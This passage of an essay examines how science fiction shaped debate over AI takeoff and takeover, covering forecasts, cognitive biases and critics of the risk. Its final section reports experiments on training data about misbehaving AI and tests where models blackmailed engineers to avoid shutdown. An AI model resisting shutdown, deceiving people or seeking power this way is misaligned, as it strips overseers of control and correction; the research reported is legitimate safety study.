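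Writing a forecast out in full can expose problems that a summary would hide. The group tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months. It couldn't find a believable way to get the rival governments to wait that long, so it settled for an ending in which a short delay happens to be enough. That failure is arguably more informative than either ending the group published. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and describes a slowdown that America and China agree on. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo calls it a proposal rather than a prediction.

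Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of these problems by not presenting the details of their story as predictions. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be sure you will lose without being able to predict any of the moves. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a flaw in Sable's plan refutes the book. But it also means that no error in Sable's story could count against them, and their confidence in the ending has to rest on the arguments in the rest of the book. *AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong, because it gives dates that anyone can check against what happens.

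## Whether fiction informed or distorted the debate

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote down some of what they read and what they took from it. Most researchers never do, so finding out means asking them. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, presents the interviews as a pilot study and adds evidence others had already collected.

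They found six areas where literature plays a part: what people research, whether they enter the field, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they picture the societies their work might lead to. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you what you research* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples. Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to work on robots that think. Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks consider a "cooler interface", though it didn't give them their research ideas. One research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint to read them. Some of the books weren't science fiction; a researcher working on computers and emotion said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people.

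Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are very rare and often apocryphal, or at least less clear than they seem. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. His fictional space elevator did directly influence Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying to design one, but they failed.

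Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study can't show whether fiction changed what researchers believe about takeoff. Even if its twenty participants had been a random sample, a role for fiction that five of them mentioned could apply to about 9 to 49 per cent of British AI researchers. The study was also designed to examine reading habits rather than forecasts. Testing for an effect on forecasts would mean comparing readers of takeover stories with people who knew as much about AI but hadn't read them. Even then, people who already expected a fast takeoff might have been more likely to choose those stories. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, examined one case in more depth, the reading of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, but one man's papers can't show what is typical of AI researchers.

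Testimony about a novel's influence can also be unreliable, because a favourite novel can be part of someone's public image. When Nautilus asked six science fiction authors about the technology billionaires who say that novels inspired them, N. K. Jemisin replied that she didn't think any science fiction had influenced them, and that they probably claimed it had in order to seem clever. She was guessing, but that possibility is a reason to give more weight to testimony that credits a story with a particular idea, as Yudkowsky did when he credited Egan and Asimov with the problem of fixed goals.

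### Fictional evidence

The best-known argument that fiction distorts the debate is Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, available on Read the Sequences. He published it in October 2007, thirteen months before he began debating Hanson, and LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces that phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. The essay begins with his complaint that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

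He thought people treated invented events as historical cases that had happened somewhere else and might happen again, even though they didn't believe the films. Nobody who had seen *Terminator 2* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the film's nuclear war. But people said things like "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use about a war in fourteenth-century Italy.

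Yudkowsky's main objection is that a story has to leave out its author's uncertainty. He illustrates this with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Nobody could read a novel written that way, so the author has to pick one weapon, and one version of every other detail.

He also argues that starting from a film, by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?", skips nearly all the work of finding an idea that deserves consideration. The film's scenario, in which machines keep people in capsules, is so specific that he calls it a 100-bit proposition. Each bit halves the odds, so before any evidence they are about one in 10^30. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise them to one to four, and another seven would make them 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed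 just to make the scenario worth considering.

This argument leaves some room for fiction, because writers sometimes find an idea that deserves consideration. In 1979 Hogan wrote a novel about testing whether people could still switch off an advanced machine. Good had complained in the 1960s that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed such questions, and Yudkowsky and three colleagues didn't publish "Corrigibility", one of the first technical papers on the problem, until 2015. The novel doesn't seem to have led to the paper, but in the 1980s the question would have been easier to find in a bookshop than in a university library.

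A story can raise a question without being evidence about the answer. It should change someone's mind only to the extent that its author was more likely to write it if the events were plausible. Cameron has said that *The Terminator* grew out of a nightmare about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire, and he could have had that nightmare whether or not AI was dangerous. So a person who thinks an AI takeover has a 10 per cent chance should still think so after seeing the film. A careful writer might be twice as likely to write a story if its events were plausible. Learning that such a writer had chosen the subject would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 18 for a person who knew nothing else about the story.

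Dismissing the risk of an AI takeover because it sounds like *The Terminator* is the same mistake as using the film as evidence for a takeover. A risk's resemblance to science fiction would count against it only if writers avoided plausible events, and there is little sign that they do. They choose exciting events, some of which are plausible.

Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence, once caught himself committing it. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody pointed out that the character with the most advanced brain implants in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then wondered what he was saying. The character never existed, so his injuries couldn't show anything about brain implants. This is one of the few documented cases of someone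 treating a story as evidence in a technical argument about AI.

Yudkowsky was both the first critic of fictional evidence and a leading advocate of fast takeoff. The two positions are compatible because he thought the films made the danger look too small. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that win after a long struggle, whereas he expected a superintelligence to win almost at once by "snapping nanotechnological fingers". But his image is just as vivid as the films' and depends on machines nobody has built, and rejecting Hollywood's version doesn't make his any more likely.

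### Why details persuade people

One of the effects Yudkowsky worried about is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it by playing people lists of names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Skynet's fame could similarly make a sudden AI takeover seem more likely than less dramatic failures that no film has made memorable, such as a gradual loss of control over the economy.

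The other effect is the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a detailed event is more likely than a simpler event that includes it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break would follow. The average answers were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the experts rated them more than three times as likely because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

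A detailed takeover scenario probably affects readers in the same way. The experiment shows only that the two answers can't both be right, so the story may not have pushed readers' estimates too high. The forecasters who saw only the short question may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion. Similarly, someone who says an AI could never get control of anything may not have thought of how it might. A scenario can correct that mistake and then cause the opposite one, if the reader starts to believe that a takeover would follow the particular route it describes.

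It's hard to say how strongly films about AI affect people's judgement. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio found in 2006 that students picked up false facts from short stories even after a warning that the stories contained errors. Yudkowsky suspected that a two-hour film could do far more damage to a person's judgement than a glimpse of a single word. But in Carpenter and Young's survey on autonomous weapons, a reminder of science fiction films had a noticeable effect only on keen fans, so he may have overestimated the influence of films.

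### Judging an idea by its believers

In a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. He distinguished the inside view of an argument, which examines its steps, from the outside view, which considers who is making it and how they behave. He gave the example of people in robes who come to your door and prove that a UFO is on its way. Even if you can't refute their argument, you can take their robes into account when deciding whether to believe them.

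Some of his inside arguments are jokes with a serious point. His most brilliant room-mate used his intelligence mainly to play *World of Warcraft*, so a superintelligence might not want to conquer anything either. Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip, because their ability depends on a whole civilisation. That last point is close to what Hanson and Sandberg had argued, and it's still one of the better reasons to expect a takeoff to take more than a few days.

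Two of his arguments have aged badly. He said that nobody could test ideas about AI risk by experiment with the technology of the time. He also said that a trained neural network had no part that anyone could keep adjusting to improve it, "short of retraining on even more data". Ten years later, METR was measuring how much AI sped up AI research, and models were helping their developers plan the retraining.

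Cegłowski's outside view is harder to test. He points out that believers in superintelligence expect an all-powerful being, promise immortality, feel a great urgency and need money. Their resemblance to a cult is real and is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it can't replace that check. In his own opening example, physicists wondered before the first atomic test whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. To outsiders, that must have sounded like the belief of an apocalyptic cult, but the physicists dealt with it by doing the calculation.

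Cegłowski also describes a habit he calls "AI cosplay", in which people who expect a superintelligence start behaving as they imagine it would. Bostrom lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thought some people in Silicon Valley were treating the list as advice. He offers impressions rather than data, but if he is right, the takeover scenario has affected how powerful people act as well as what they fear. The source in this case is a philosopher's book rather than fiction.

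His remedy is "We need better scifi!", and he recommends Lem. Lem is a good choice, but he wrote about the intelligence explosion too, and his *Golem XIV* is one of the most thoughtful versions of it in fiction.

In his 2017 BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the fear of runaway AI to the technology industry and doesn't blame science fiction. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies behave the same way, pursuing one goal, ignoring the consequences and trying to destroy every competitor. He concludes that their owners have imagined "a devil in their own image". He thinks their fear is sincere but reveals more about them than about AI.

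Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a likeness between two things can't show that one of them is imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power stations, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He also said that the worry about runaway AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. The idea is much older, since at IBM in 1958 Good had already described an intelligence explosion.

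Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly arguing that companies are dangerous, which can be true whether or not AI is. They also noticed that Alexander's reply gave no positive reason to fear AI. Both criticisms are fair. Chiang may well have explained why the strawberry story appealed to billionaires in 2017, but he gives much less reason to think it couldn't happen. His main argument is that a truly intelligent machine would stop and ask whether its plan was a good idea. A machine could do that, though, and still judge the plan by how many strawberries it produced.

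Nuclear weapons show that an idea's origin in fiction doesn't decide whether it's true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He later said that he kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what a chain reaction would mean. But Wells had the mechanism wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, and Szilard had to get the physics elsewhere.

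### Stross against his own readers

Stross complains instead that people admire futures they ought to avoid. In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...* (Scientific American, 2023), he argues that rich men have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He says writers like him are entertainers who recycle one another's material, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". He compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models.

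If Stross is right about recycling, that weakens the common argument that takeover stories should be taken seriously because so many writers thought of them. Writers who got the plot from an earlier novel don't add independent support for it.

Readers sometimes misunderstand warnings. According to Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, readers of *Accelerando* used to write to Stross assuming he was a zealous believer. He told Nautilus that he regretted not stressing how terrible the novel's Singularity is for humanity. Cory Doctorow said that many people had written to him that they were going to build the reputation-based society in his first novel, which is about how badly such a society works. The economist Noah Smith agrees in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that this can happen, but his example is *Liar's Poker*, Michael Lewis's memoir warning about bond trading, which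 brought Lewis a flood of letters asking how to get into the business. The problem therefore isn't limited to fiction.

Stross is very sceptical of takeoff itself. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his prediction that there would not be "a hard take-off, or a slow take-off", only machines that became more and more attentive to people's needs. He was right about the attentive machines, which more than a billion people now use. His prediction that there would be no takeoff looks much weaker now that the same kind of machine is speeding up AI research.

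### What a plot needs

The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that science fiction is useful for brainstorming, but that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". Her point gives a fairer test for distortion than whether a forecast resembles a film. If a feature is in a story because the plot needs it, people debating runaway AI should keep it only if a separate argument supports it.

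| Feature of the stories | Why a plot needs it | What became of it in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | A single opponent is easier to follow | Still possible, if one company keeps its methods secret |
| One night | The same characters can see the start and the end | Mostly replaced by months or years |
| A sudden awakening | It surprises everyone | Mostly dropped, because developers build the abilities on purpose |
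| A visible enemy | The heroes have something to fight | Mostly dropped, because an AI would do better to seem helpful |
| Survivors who fight back | Somebody has to be the hero | No argument requires it |

Of the ideas in these stories, takeover by a single machine has lasted best, because Yudkowsky and later researchers found economic arguments for it that don't depend on fiction. The idea that it could happen in one night has lasted less well, because a takeoff in hours became an extreme case once researchers began to estimate the speed from equations and measurements.

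Fiction also understates the danger by giving humans a visible enemy and letting some of them survive. Skynet reveals itself by starting a nuclear war, then fights survivors armed with rifles for 32 years and loses. Yudkowsky's essay quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning. Bostrom wrote that such an ending may be more probable than a successful fight against robots, but that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". The famous stories tend to exaggerate how fast a takeover would be and understate how well a very intelligent machine would plan it.

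They also draw attention away from less famous stories. Leinster's Joe, a household appliance in a 1946 story, gives poison recipes and counterfeiting methods to anyone who asks. That is closer than Skynet to what worries AI companies from day to day, but few people would think of Joe when somebody mentions dangerous AI.

### Takeover stories as training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of online text, including stories about AIs that turn on people, so a model might learn to behave like the AIs in those stories. Branwen's fictional AI, Clippy, does this. The AI researcher Alex Turner raised the concern about real models in 2025, in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, and asked for experiments.

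Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions in a way that would help the model gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

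| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI in a model's training data evidently affects its behavior, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed research and news about AI along with the novels, and the added documents included imitation papers and textbooks as well as stories. The harmful effect was also the smaller one. After further training turned all four models into assistants, the one that had been trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

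OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. In situations like those in the documents, the first copy still behaved better, though by a smaller margin than Tice and colleagues had found. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks, and on some tests the second copy behaved better.

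Anthropic has nevertheless blamed fiction in one case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that Claude "most likely learned" such behaviour from science fiction stories. The researchers know the model well, but their view is weaker evidence than a comparison of two models trained on different text would be.

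The AI Futures Project has an obvious stake in whether writing about misaligned AI makes models misaligned, because models now learn from its *AI 2027*. In *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, the project accepts that this can happen under the right conditions but doubts that it matters much in practice. It cites an experiment in which documents about AIs cheating on their tasks made a model cheat more, until fairly simple further training removed most of the effect. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that the project has also suggested giving an AI a million stories about AIs that behave well, and that one organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore an AI fiction publishing house.
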